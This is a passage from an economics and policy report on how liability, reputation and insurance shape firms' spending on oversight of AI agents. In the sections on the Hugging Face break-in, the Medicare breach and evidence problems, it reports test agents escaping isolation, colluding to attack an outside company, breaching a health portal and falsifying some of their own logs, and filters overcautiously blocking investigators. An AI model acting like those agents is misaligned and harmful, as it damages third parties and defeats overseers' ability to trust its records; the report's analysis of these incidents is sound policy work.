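The model assumes a single budget that protects everybody equally, but a firm can spend the right total amount and still put too much of it into protecting itself. Backups, for example, protect the firm's own files but do nothing for customers whose data has leaked. The threshold rule is biased in the same way. Suppose each email an agent sends has a 1% chance of an error that costs the firm $100 and the recipient $2,000. A $2 check that catches 85% of these errors would save the firm only $0.85 per email on average, so the firm skips it, even though it would save the firm and the recipient a combined $17.85.

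### Customers can leave, and strangers cannot

How much of the external loss comes back to the firm depends partly on who suffers it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, divides accidents into those that hurt a firm's customers and those that hurt third parties, and concludes from a review of economic theory that markets do more to prevent the first kind. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks.)

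In the simplest theory, customers know how safe each firm is and pay accordingly. Suppose the $20 million of external loss in the worked example would fall on 2,000 customers, at $10,000 each. Each customer expects to lose about $289 a year if the firm spends $205,600 on oversight, and about $58 if it spends $437,800. Informed customers would pay up to $231 a year more for the safer service, or $461,700 altogether, well above the $232,200 the extra oversight costs. The firm would then choose the best budget without any law requiring it.

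Staufer and colleagues found that few AI agents come with published safety evaluations, so buyers can see very little about how safe an agent is. Trout reports that, in most models, care falls further below the best level when buyers can see less of a product's safety.

Reputation can partly make up for this, because customers who can't judge safety in advance may still leave after a failure. Suppose each of the 2,000 customers would bring the firm $10,000 in future profit. If there is a 50% chance that customers learn of a failure and trace it to the firm, and half of them would then leave, the firm expects to lose another $5 million. That doubles its private loss and raises its best budget to $305,600, which closes 43% of the gap. The best budget for everyone stays the same if the customers who leave find equally good service elsewhere. Reputation would close the whole gap only if every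 customer were certain to find out and leave.

Reputation works best where failures are visible, customers can easily switch, and each customer's future business is worth at least as much as the harm they suffer. It works badly for a leak of bank details, because a customer who is defrauded months later may not know which company lost the data. It can also push spending on oversight too high when a failure attracts publicity out of proportion to the damage.

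Customers can also sue under their contract, though it may limit what they recover, and possibly under product liability law. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brings together several lawsuits over harm allegedly linked to OpenAI's chatbot. Florida's attorney general sued over the same product in June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). These cases concern conversations rather than agents, but they show that harm to users can cost the developer money.

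People outside the firm have no contract with it and no business to withdraw. The firm's concern for its reputation protects them only if its customers care about harm to others or see that harm as a warning that they could be next. Trout compares harm to outsiders with pollution, where liability has to provide most of the protection that customers get from prices and reputation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

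Trout's examples of harm to third parties include an AI model that escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation organisation METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

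Hugging Face paid for the immediate response. Its staff worked around the clock, rebuilt the affected systems, replaced stolen credentials and improved their alarms, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It also brought in outside forensic specialists. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review their accounts, which left a little of the work to thousands of people who had even less to do with OpenAI's test.

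Other companies' safeguards caused part of the harm. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to run an open model on its own computers instead. Oversight can therefore harm outsiders as well as protect them, and a full calculation of the best budget would subtract that harm from the benefits of oversight.

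OpenAI bore some of the loss too. Fortune (2026) reported that the company paused AI training for two weeks and introduced new security measures. OpenAI also gave METR roughly $400,000 worth of free model use for the investigation. METR took no payment, so it paid for its own staff's time.

According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for the agents' records so that researchers could study them. He also asked for $100 million of computing power so that Hugging Face's community could build defences. Delangue based the $100 million on what future defences might need, so it doesn't indicate the size of the external loss. TechSpot reported that he was not suing.

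In *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*, Ticong asks who should pay when one company's experiment creates work for another that never agreed to take part. Ticong advises victims to record their labour and outside expenses from the start, since they will need those records to recover any of these costs.

Governments then raised the possible cost to OpenAI. In August, 15 states demanded an explanation (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). They warned in their letter that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws (quoted in City & State PA, 2026). California opened an investigation, served a subpoena in September and sued in November.

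The incident shows that an agent's failure can do real harm to an outsider, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI spent too little on oversight because the harm would fall on someone else. METR notes that agents later compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, so better oversight would have protected OpenAI too. Delangue told Fortune (2026) that reading agents' logs was a basic part of monitoring them. If he is right, OpenAI may have skipped a check that was worth paying for just to protect itself, which would make it more like the wholesaler that bought nothing than the one that chose the filter.

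### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

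In such a case, the agency that runs the portal has to investigate and repair it, and patients bear the risk to their privacy. Neither can respond as a dissatisfied customer would, because Medicare has no competitor that patients could move their records to. The main risk for OpenAI is political, since stricter Australian rules could cost it far more than the harm this breach did.

The three-month delay affects a firm's incentives because the firm faces no claims, fines or lost customers over a failure that nobody outside it knows about. If failures that become known bring penalties much larger than the harm, the firm has good reason both to prevent failures and to keep quiet about them.

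### How liability moves the loss onto the firm

Liability makes a firm pay for harm to others, and so turns external loss into private loss. If a failure costs the firm L directly, and it has a chance π of having to pay damages D, the firm will treat its loss from a failure as

L + πD

In the worked example, suppose the firm would owe outsiders their full $20 million whenever they could establish its responsibility.

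| Chance of having to pay | Loss the firm plans for | Firm's best budget | Chance of failure | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5 million | $205,600 | 2.9% | 0% |
| 10% | $7 million | $254,200 | 2.1% | 21% |
| 25% | $10 million | $305,600 | 1.4% | 43% |
| 50% | $15 million | $364,100 | 0.96% | 68% |
| 100% | $25 million | $437,800 | 0.58% | 100% |

Even a one-in-four chance of having to pay damages closes 43% of the gap. A court could close the rest by dividing the damages by that chance. If the firm pays only a quarter of the time, damages of $80 million would give it the same incentive as paying $20 million every time, provided it can pay the full $80 million.

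The formula also shows why a firm might spend money to avoid blame. With a 50% chance of paying, the firm's oversight and expected losses total about $508,400 a year. If it could cut that chance to 10% by keeping poor records or delaying disclosure, the total would fall to $398,400. Concealment would therefore be worth up to $110,000 a year to the firm. It would also make the firm's agent more dangerous, because the firm would cut its oversight. Liability therefore works better alongside a duty to report failures, with a penalty for failing to report that exceeds what the firm could save.

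All this assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if its care fell below a standard set by the court. If that standard is $437,800 of oversight, a firm that meets it bears a total cost of $466,700, which is the oversight plus the firm's own expected loss. Falling short is cheaper only if the chance of having to pay for the harm is below about 31%. Above that, the firm meets the standard in full, whereas under strict liability a 31% chance would close only about half the gap.

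A negligence rule can thus achieve more when enforcement is patchy, but only if the court knows the right standard. The right level of oversight differs between firms, and Trout cites work by Daniel Spulber showing that applying one standard to firms with different costs leads some to take too much care and others too little. A negligence rule also requires courts to judge a firm's oversight budget, even though the firm itself may not know what its oversight achieves.

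### What firms can be made to pay today

California's lawsuit is the clearest attempt so far to make a developer pay for harm its agents did to someone outside the firm. The California Attorney General's Office (2026), in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. That spending is part of the external loss even when it succeeds in preventing a break-in.

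California Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to restore money that people and organisations lost and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. He also wants OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from those he is challenging, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

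The penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each incident were one violation, 80 incidents would cost OpenAI $200,000, a trivial sum for a company of its size. If the court instead counted each of a million misled users as a violation, the total would be $2.5 billion.

Making a firm give up the profits it gained by underspending on oversight may deter it less than it seems to. The firm in the worked example gains $116,800 a year by spending $205,600 on oversight instead of $437,800. If it had a 50% chance of having to hand that gain back, it would still come out $58,400 ahead on average. A court order to change its practices could matter more, because it would require the oversight directly.

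The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is at an earlier stage. It confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Axios (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Responding to an inquiry costs money even if it finds no wrongdoing. The commission is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which applies more easily to a broken promise to customers than to damage done to a stranger.

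The EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to developers with turnover above €500 million.

This maximum fine depends on the size of the company, not the size of the harm. A developer with €10 billion of turnover could be fined up to €300 million. If it had a 10% chance of paying the full amount after a failure, its expected fine would be €30 million. That is about right for a failure that does €30 million of damage to others, but far too little for one that does €1 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which could cost a large developer much more than a fine.

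Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the fines would not apply to the kind of activity that harmed Hugging Face.

Fines go to governments, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, lets victims claim compensation. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and holds the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove,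 courts can also presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely.

The directive covers only some of the harm that agents do. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for property or data they use only for work. Companies cannot claim, so the directive would not have helped Hugging Face. It also excludes purely financial losses, so customers who lost money to fraud after a leak of bank details would have to rely on other laws, such as those on data protection.

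### When liability deters useful agents

Firms that face liability are sometimes right to abandon an agent, though one objection to liability is that they may also abandon agents that do more good than harm. If the agent in the worked example earned its firm $500,000 a year and benefited nobody else, a firm without liability would use it, because oversight and the firm's own losses would cost only $349,900. Adding outsiders' losses would bring the cost to $927,000. Even with the best oversight, the total cost would be $582,100, which is more than the agent earns, so full liability would make the firm give it up.

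The objection is stronger when an agent benefits people who do not pay for it. Suppose customers gain another $200,000 a year that the firm can't charge for. With the best oversight, the agent is now worth $117,900 more than it costs, but full liability still makes the firm abandon it, because the firm pays for all the harm and collects only part of the benefit. Without liability, however, the firm would run the agent with too little oversight, leaving everyone together $227,000 worse off than if it had abandoned the agent. A subsidy for the uncharged benefit would solve the problem without weakening the firm's incentive to take care.

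Evidence on liability from other industries is mixed. Trout cites research finding that more liability can either encourage or discourage innovation, depending on how much already exists, and other research finding that it sometimes does little for product safety. Both findings concern products and their buyers. They are a reason for caution about adding liability where customers already punish unsafe firms, but a much weaker reason to leave people who aren't customers without a legal claim.

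Full compensation can also make victims less careful. Hugging Face closed a weakness in its own systems after the break-in and arranged for serious alarms to reach somebody within minutes. A company that could count on recovering all its losses would have less reason to take such steps beforehand. Courts can reduce this by awarding less to victims who neglected basic precautions.

### When nobody can prove who caused the harm

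Victims can hold a firm liable only if they can identify it, which is harder with agents than with most products. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July 2026, it said it did not know which model was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers. Without that disclosure, a victim might not have known whom to sue.

Even when everyone agrees whose agents were involved, the evidence may be hard to use. METR's investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and received more than a thousand records of individual agents' work. The records were so long that METR had to delegate much of the reading to its own AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified some entries, though only on a small scale, so a court could not assume that an agent's logs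 are accurate. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

The cause of a loss may be uncertain even with perfect records. Suppose a firm's agent leaks the bank details of 10,000 customers, 200 of whom would have suffered fraud that year anyway. The leak adds another 100 cases. Each of the 300 victims can show only a one-in-three chance that the leak was responsible. If courts require proof that the leak was more likely than not the cause, the firm pays nobody, although it caused 100 frauds. If they presume that the leak caused every case, the firm pays for three times the harm it did. Paying each victim a third of their loss would make the firm pay the right total, but courts would need a good estimate of how many frauds would have happened without the leak.

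## Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause, and what insurance changes

A victim who can prove which firm's agent caused a loss may still recover little if the firm is judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Its owners can lose only what the firm is worth, so they have no financial reason to prevent losses beyond that amount. Insurance can provide more money for victims, but it makes the firm more careful only under certain conditions.

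### Liability stops at the firm's assets

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) set out the standard analysis. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, so they take no more care than if the harm were $30,000. A firm with assets A likewise treats any loss above A as if it were A.

In the worked example, a failure would cost the firm $5 million and outsiders $20 million. Suppose the law makes the firm pay for all $25 million, but the firm is worth only $8 million. It plans for a loss of $8 million, so its best budget is ln(kvA)/k, or about $273,400, compared with $437,800 for the firm and outsiders together. The table assumes that the firm's own $5 million of losses uses up its assets first and victims receive whatever is left.

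| Firm's assets | Firm's best budget | Chance of failure | Outsiders' expected yearly loss after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0 | 12% | $2,400,000 |
| $2 million | $73,400 | 7.2% | $1,442,700 |
| $5 million | $205,600 | 2.9% | $577,100 |
| $8 million | $273,400 | 1.8% | $306,600 |
| $15 million | $364,100 | 0.96% | $96,200 |
| $25 million | $437,800 | 0.58% | $0 |

Larger damages cannot correct this underspending. If the firm worth $8 million had only a one-in-four chance of having to pay, it would spend about $225,800 on oversight. It would spend the same amount even if a court quadrupled the damages to $80 million to make up for the times firms escape liability, because it could not pay even the original $20 million.

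Shavell points out that judgment-proof firms also take on too many risky activities. The firm worth $8 million expects oversight and its own losses to cost $417,700 a year, so it will use an agent that earns $500,000 a year. But the agent's total cost, including losses that fall on others, is $724,300 a year, which leaves society as a whole $224,300 worse off.

A negligence rule, under which a careful firm owes outsiders nothing, reduces the problem. If the standard is $437,800 of oversight, any firm worth more than about $11.2 million would find it cheaper to meet the standard, but the firm worth $8 million would still fall short. Under strict liability, a firm would need $25 million in assets before it spent $437,800 on oversight.

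### Why a poor firm may take more care, or less

In Shavell's model, care takes effort but no money. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, considered care that a firm pays for in cash, and showed that a firm at risk of bankruptcy may then take too little care or too much. Victims cannot later seize money that the firm has spent on oversight, so if the firm has a 50% chance of going bankrupt anyway, each dollar of oversight costs its owners only 50 cents on average.

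Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this discount hardly matters when failures are rare. In the worked example, the chance of failure at the chosen budget is about 1.8%, so a dollar of oversight costs the owners about 98 cents. Spending on oversight also leaves the firm with slightly less to lose. Together, these two effects lower its budget only from $273,400 to about $271,100. Trout adds that the discount applies only to measures that lower the probability of harm, so it gives a firm no extra reason to buy measures that limit the damage.

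Owners may also care about future profits. Trout describes a 2017 model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which owners lose both the firm's current assets and its future profits in bankruptcy. If the firm worth $8 million would also lose future profits worth $12 million today, it plans for a $20 million loss and spends about $405,600. If the lost profits were worth more than $17 million, it would spend more than $437,800.

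The same desire to survive can reduce oversight in a firm that is running out of cash, because it may fear closing next month more than it fears a lawsuit. Evans and Gilpatric show that such a firm can take even less care than we would expect from its limited assets alone. A start-up trying to reach its next funding round is in this position.

Pollution records suggest that firms cause more harm when they are short of cash. Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, found that US firms had more spills when their cash flow was low in the same year or the years before. Spills were not related to future cash flow, which suggests that they were not simply an early sign of a failing business. Two natural experiments, in which firms' finances changed for outside reasons, gave the same result. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, followed about 350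 US firms that went bankrupt and found that their releases of pollutants above permitted limits rose by 50% as bankruptcy approached. After filing, their compliance returned to its earlier level. Limited assets alone cannot easily explain that recovery, because filing for bankruptcy does not make a firm richer.

Expecting a government rescue can weaken a firm's incentives even when it has plenty of assets. Suppose a firm can afford the full $25 million but sees an even chance that the government will compensate the victims instead. It plans for a loss of $15 million and spends $364,100. Trout argues that governments cannot credibly promise to refuse help after a disaster or to let a critical industry collapse. They could charge firms for this implicit protection, but they often set the price badly. The US programme that backs terrorism insurance, for example, does not match its charges to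 each insurer's risk.

### Moving dangerous work into small companies

Limited liability gives a large company a reason to put its riskiest work in a small subsidiary. Suppose a company worth $100 million moves the agent in the worked example to a subsidiary worth $8 million. If courts treat the two companies as separate, the group's expected yearly cost falls by $164,400, from $582,100 to $417,700. Outsiders who used to be fully compensated now expect to lose $306,600 a year.

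Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this behaviour in industries where workers were exposed to substances that caused disease many years later. A company could hand the dangerous task to a small separate firm, which might no longer exist when the workers fell ill. They link changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to the number of small corporations entering risky industries, and their estimates imply that the wish to avoid liability raised the number of small corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. This evidence is indirect, since small firms can enter an industry for many reasons. It also concerns harms that take unusually long to appear, while many of an agent's mistakes, such as a wrong payment, are discovered within weeks.

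More recent evidence comes from sales of old oil and gas wells. A well's owner must eventually seal it, which typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Sarah Armitage, Judson Boomhower and Catherine Hausman studied such sales in four US states and found that large companies transfer low-value wells to companies with fewer wells and lower profits, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026). The transfers may save some costs but are associated with greater environmental risk.

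A company could shield its assets from liability for harm caused by AI agents by hiring a small contractor to run them. One remedy is to hold the client or parent company liable as well, which would put the larger company's assets at risk again. But this would also create liability for companies that use small contractors for ordinary reasons, such as their expertise.

### What insurance does to the incentive

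A judgment-proof firm that cares only about its average profit will not choose to buy liability insurance. Shavell's injurer with $30,000 would have to pay a premium for $100,000 of cover, and seven-tenths of that premium would pay for losses that bankruptcy already removes. In the worked example, full cover at a fair price would bring the total yearly cost of oversight, premium and the firm's own losses to $582,100, compared with $417,700 without insurance. Cautious owners might buy it anyway, but Shavell shows that even they will not if the firm's assets are low enough. (Managers who disregard rare losses have a further reason to decline.)

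If a law or a customer requires the firm to buy cover, the effect on oversight depends on whether the insurer can observe it. An insurer that can will lower the premium as oversight rises, so the firm saves money by being careful. If the insurer cannot observe it, the premium stays the same whatever the firm does, and cover reduces the firm's reason to take care. Economists call that reduction moral hazard. For the firm worth $8 million:

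| Cover for harm to outsiders | Budget if the insurer observes oversight | Budget if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | $273,400 | $273,400 |
| $5 million | $343,500 | $273,400 |
| $10 million | $390,400 | $273,400 |
| $20 million | $437,800 | $205,600 |

When the insurer observes oversight, even $5 million of cover closes 43% of the gap between what the firm would spend on oversight and what would be best for everyone. When the insurer does not observe it, cover of up to $17 million does not change the firm's oversight budget, because a failure would still bankrupt the firm. With full cover, the firm would survive a failure, so it spends only enough to protect itself from its own $5 million loss, and the chance of a failure rises from 1.8% to 2.9%. Victims are better off because they are paid in full, but the combined cost to everyone rises by about $202,700 a year. These figures ignore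 the small reduction in the firm's assets from paying the premium.

A government could instead require firms to own a minimum amount of assets. Shavell's 2005 paper compares the two policies. An asset requirement keeps out the firms with the weakest incentives to be careful and does not make the remaining firms less careful, so it can be the better policy when insurers cannot observe care. But it also keeps out some firms that would do more good than harm. If the agent earned $800,000 a year, using it would benefit society overall even with the oversight that the firm worth $8 million would choose, but a rule requiring $25 million in assets would forbid that firm from using it.

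Compulsory insurance can also exclude useful firms that cannot afford the premium before they start earning. Shavell therefore finds that the best requirement may be less than full cover. When insurers can observe how much care firms take, the best insurance requirement does better than the best asset requirement, because it leads the firms that remain in business to take more care as well as limiting which firms can enter.

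### What happened when Texas required oil companies to be insured

The best evidence on compulsory insurance comes from Texas, which passed a law in June 2001 requiring oil and gas companies to hold a bond. A bond is a form of insurance that pays for damage if the company cannot. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to measure what changed. Insurers based premiums on a company's finances and safety record (American Economic Association, *Risky business*, 2019), so the policy resembled the case in which insurers can observe how careful a company is.

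Texas required each company to comply with the rule when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose a later deadline. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of companies that already had to hold a bond with that of similar companies that did not yet need one.

Many small companies left the industry. The figures below come from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, and each year runs from March to February.

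| Companies by size | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002, as the rule took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Third fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Four-fifths of the companies in the industry had yearly revenue below about $1 million, in 2010 dollars, and their output fell by about 5% as they became subject to the rule. Most of the production they gave up moved to larger companies with better environmental records, but some high-cost production ended. Boomhower suggests that some of the production that ended may have done more harm than good.

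Pollution fell much more than output. Companies that leave the industry sometimes abandon wells without sealing them, and the state may then have to pay to seal them. Among the smallest 80% of companies, the number of abandoned wells per site fell by 76%. Across the industry, violations of water protection rules fell by about 24%. The decline came from small companies, with no meaningful change among large ones, as the theory predicts if limited assets had caused the problem.

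Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled from a well, fell by about 69%, but it is less certain how much of this fall the policy caused. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to companies, and so could not show that small companies caused the decline. The before-and-after comparison also starts when the law passed, nine months before anyone had to hold a bond. Some companies may have improved early to get better premiums, but other changes could have contributed. Using neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, Boomhower estimated a 51% fall in blowouts. Comparisons with Louisiana also supported the findings on departures and abandoned wells, but were too imprecise to confirm the fall in output.

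### How much of this applies to small firms with agents

A small firm's agent can do far more damage than the firm can pay for. For example, a bookkeeping company worth $300,000 might use an agent that can make payments from client accounts holding $40 million. If oversight cost as much as in the worked example, the company would buy none, because a firm needs at least $1.2 million at stake before the first dollar of oversight is worthwhile. In practice it would probably buy something, since simple protections such as a cap on payments may cost much less.

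The improvement in Texas may be harder to reproduce with AI agents. Insurers there could use records of each company's violations to charge careless companies more. A company that has just started using an agent has no such history, and any record it builds may stop being informative when the developer replaces the model. An insurer could ask for other evidence, such as logs, permission settings and the results of tests with planted errors, but checking it could cost too much for a small policy. If the fair premium were $3,000 a year, for example, a $5,000 inspection would cost more than the year's expected claims.

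Some small companies would stop using agents if they had to insure them. Work might then move to larger companies that could pay for their mistakes, as happened in Texas. That would be an improvement where the small companies had used agents only because others bore the risk, but a loss where they were careful and could not prove it to an insurer.

### Whether the largest developers could pay

Trout tested whether developers of the most advanced AI models could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025, so Trout thought they could very probably pay. Many start-ups probably could not, because most of their value lies in software and skilled staff, which a bankruptcy court could not easily turn into money for victims.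 Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might be able to raise the money from investors.

Trout put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion, but Fortune reported in November 2026 that its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter alone. A $20 billion liability would now equal about three and a half months of revenue. Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, and it has committed about $895 billion to future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. It would therefore probably still need investors' help to pay the liability, but would find that help easier to get.

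Trout concludes that limited assets are not the main reason the largest developers may take too little care. Trout instead emphasises the race for market share, safety research that also benefits rivals, damage to the industry's shared reputation, and overconfidence about rare disasters. The argument rests partly on intuition, since Trout doubts that the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

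Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would have an interest in a law requiring AI insurance. The company did not fund the research, which had support from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. The conclusion on this point also runs against Trout's interest and earlier work, because inability to pay is the traditional argument for compulsory insurance. Trout still recommends compulsory insurance for other reasons.

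The $20 billion test measures what insurers can cover, and an AI disaster could do much more damage. Suppose a developer worth $300 billion could cause $1 trillion of harm. If each extra dollar of oversight removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, as in the worked example, the developer would leave the chance of disaster about 3.3 times as high as it should be. Any company is judgment-proof if the loss is large enough, so Trout's finding does not apply to disasters this large.

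Commercial insurance would help little in such a case. If the developer, worth $300 billion, bought $20 billion of cover at a premium that reflected its oversight, the chance of disaster would fall by only about 6%. The same cover would lower it by 80% for a start-up worth $5 billion. Trout has separately proposed that governments charge developers premiums for disasters too large for commercial insurers. If a disaster were so large that nobody could be compensated, the premium would work as a tax on risk, and the government could spend the money on safety.

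### When insurers make firms safer

For Trout, insurance reduces harm only if two conditions hold. Firms must have been taking too little care to begin with, and the insurer must do enough about it to outweigh the moral hazard that cover creates. An insurer has several ways to do so:

- It can charge careful firms less, or make every firm pay part of each loss.
- It can inspect a firm, require particular safeguards, and refuse cover or reject claims where they are missing.
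- It can pay for safety research or press the government for stricter rules.

US car insurers have done some of this well by jointly funding an institute that tests vehicles and publishes crash ratings. Each insurer gains when there are fewer crashes, and three large companies can coordinate more easily than millions of drivers. Trout describes such cooperation as the exception.

Trout expects insurance to do the most good for rare, very large accidents that hurt people other than the firm's customers, because market pressure does little to make firms prevent them. Evans and Gilpatric doubt that insurance can help when the problem is financial distress, and prefer asset requirements. Trout replies that an asset requirement would push struggling firms closer to closure, and that insurers can demand safeguards as well as adjust premiums. Both sides have a point, since a large premium also leaves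 a struggling firm with less cash for oversight.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), which draws on cybersecurity, where firms have bought insurance against attacks for years. Trout notes that sceptics have found failures across different kinds of insurance, where insurers have underpriced policies to win customers, failed to work together, and encouraged firms to complete checklists or conceal information to avoid liability. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2022), by Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods, examines legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential. A firm that investigates a breach through its lawyers may protect itself in court, but it also makes it harder for insurers to learn which safeguards failed.

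Cyber insurance is in some respects a closer comparison than oil drilling, because insurers of software and of agents both have to judge quickly changing defences without decades of accident records. Agents can keep more complete logs than most office systems do, which could help, but only if the insurer has a right to read them and somebody checks that they are accurate. An insurer that bases premiums on a questionnaire may charge a firm less for having a human reviewer without knowing whether that reviewer catches anything.

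Insurers may also underestimate very rare disasters, although they have more experience with them than most firms. European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving a year of foreseeable losses. A loss expected less than once in 200 years could therefore bankrupt both the firm and its insurer. If so, the insurer also has limited reason to prevent it.

### What existing policies cover

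Most insurance that pays for an agent's mistakes was written with other risks in mind. Trout describes three kinds of policy that a developer might rely on:

| Policy | When it might pay |
|---|---|
| Technology errors and omissions | A negligently built agent gives wrong information, writes faulty code or makes a trade in breach of contract |
| Commercial general liability | An agent built into a physical product injures someone or damages property |
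| Cyber | Less commonly, a negligently built agent creates a security weakness or makes a data breach worse |

Very few of these policies mention AI. In 2025, insurance brokers generally expected them to cover most of the losses seen so far, such as those from invented answers or copyright violations. Courts also tend to interpret unclear wording in the policyholder's favour. Insurers call this unintended exposure "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" losses of the 2010s, when policies written for other purposes turned out to cover computer attacks. A firm with silent cover pays a premium that does not depend on how it oversees its agents, so the insurance can weaken its incentive to oversee them without providing any check in return.

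Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Trout cites warnings from the insurers Swiss Re and Munich Re about silent exposure, where policies that don't mention AI may still cover losses it causes. Trout also cites plans for generative AI exclusions, announced in late 2025 by Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to US insurers. An exclusion leaves victims with less money to claim from. It also restores the incentive to take care for a firm with enough assets to pay, because the firm again bears the loss itself. But if a firm has few assets, the exclusion mainly shifts the loss to victims, unless the firm buys separate cover priced according to its oversight.

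A few insurers now sell cover specifically for AI, and Trout works for a company built around it. Demand can grow without a legal requirement, because business customers often insist on insurance before signing a contract. Trout notes that general liability and cyber policies are already practically a requirement for developers that sell to large companies. Customers could also require cover for agents, which would protect them but not necessarily people outside the contract.

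Limits on each claim can leave victims with little even when the firm is insured. In Trout's example, a technology company has a policy that pays up to $5 million per claim, and a data breach affecting 100,000 customers leads to 50 lawsuits. The insurer treats the breach as one claim and pays at most $5 million, or $50 per customer. Policies also almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, so the worst disasters an agent might cause are largely uninsured.

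Shared models give insurers a good reason to keep coverage limits low. Suppose an insurer sells $1 million of cover to each of 1,000 firms, and each firm has a 1% chance of a total loss each year. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the firms use the same model and a single flaw would make them all fail together, the expected payment is still $10 million a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance of having to pay $1 billion. It would need far more capital to offer the same cover, so it would have to charge more.

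For the largest risks, Trout proposes a narrow mandate requiring the major developers to buy cover for catastrophic harm to outsiders, preferably from a single specialised insurer that they own jointly. An insurer covering every major developer would have a strong reason to pay for safety research, because the insurer would benefit no matter which developer used the results. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned, since the developer would only be promising to pay itself. However, a single insurer would concentrate the shared risk that makes ordinary insurers cautious, and it would have no competitor to expose its mistakes.

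## How suppliers and competitors affect a firm's spending

A firm's best oversight budget also depends on what other companies do. A supplier's agent may pass on a harmful instruction, the developer may leave safety work to its customers, and a rival may launch its product while the firm is still testing.

### When a partner's failure can spread

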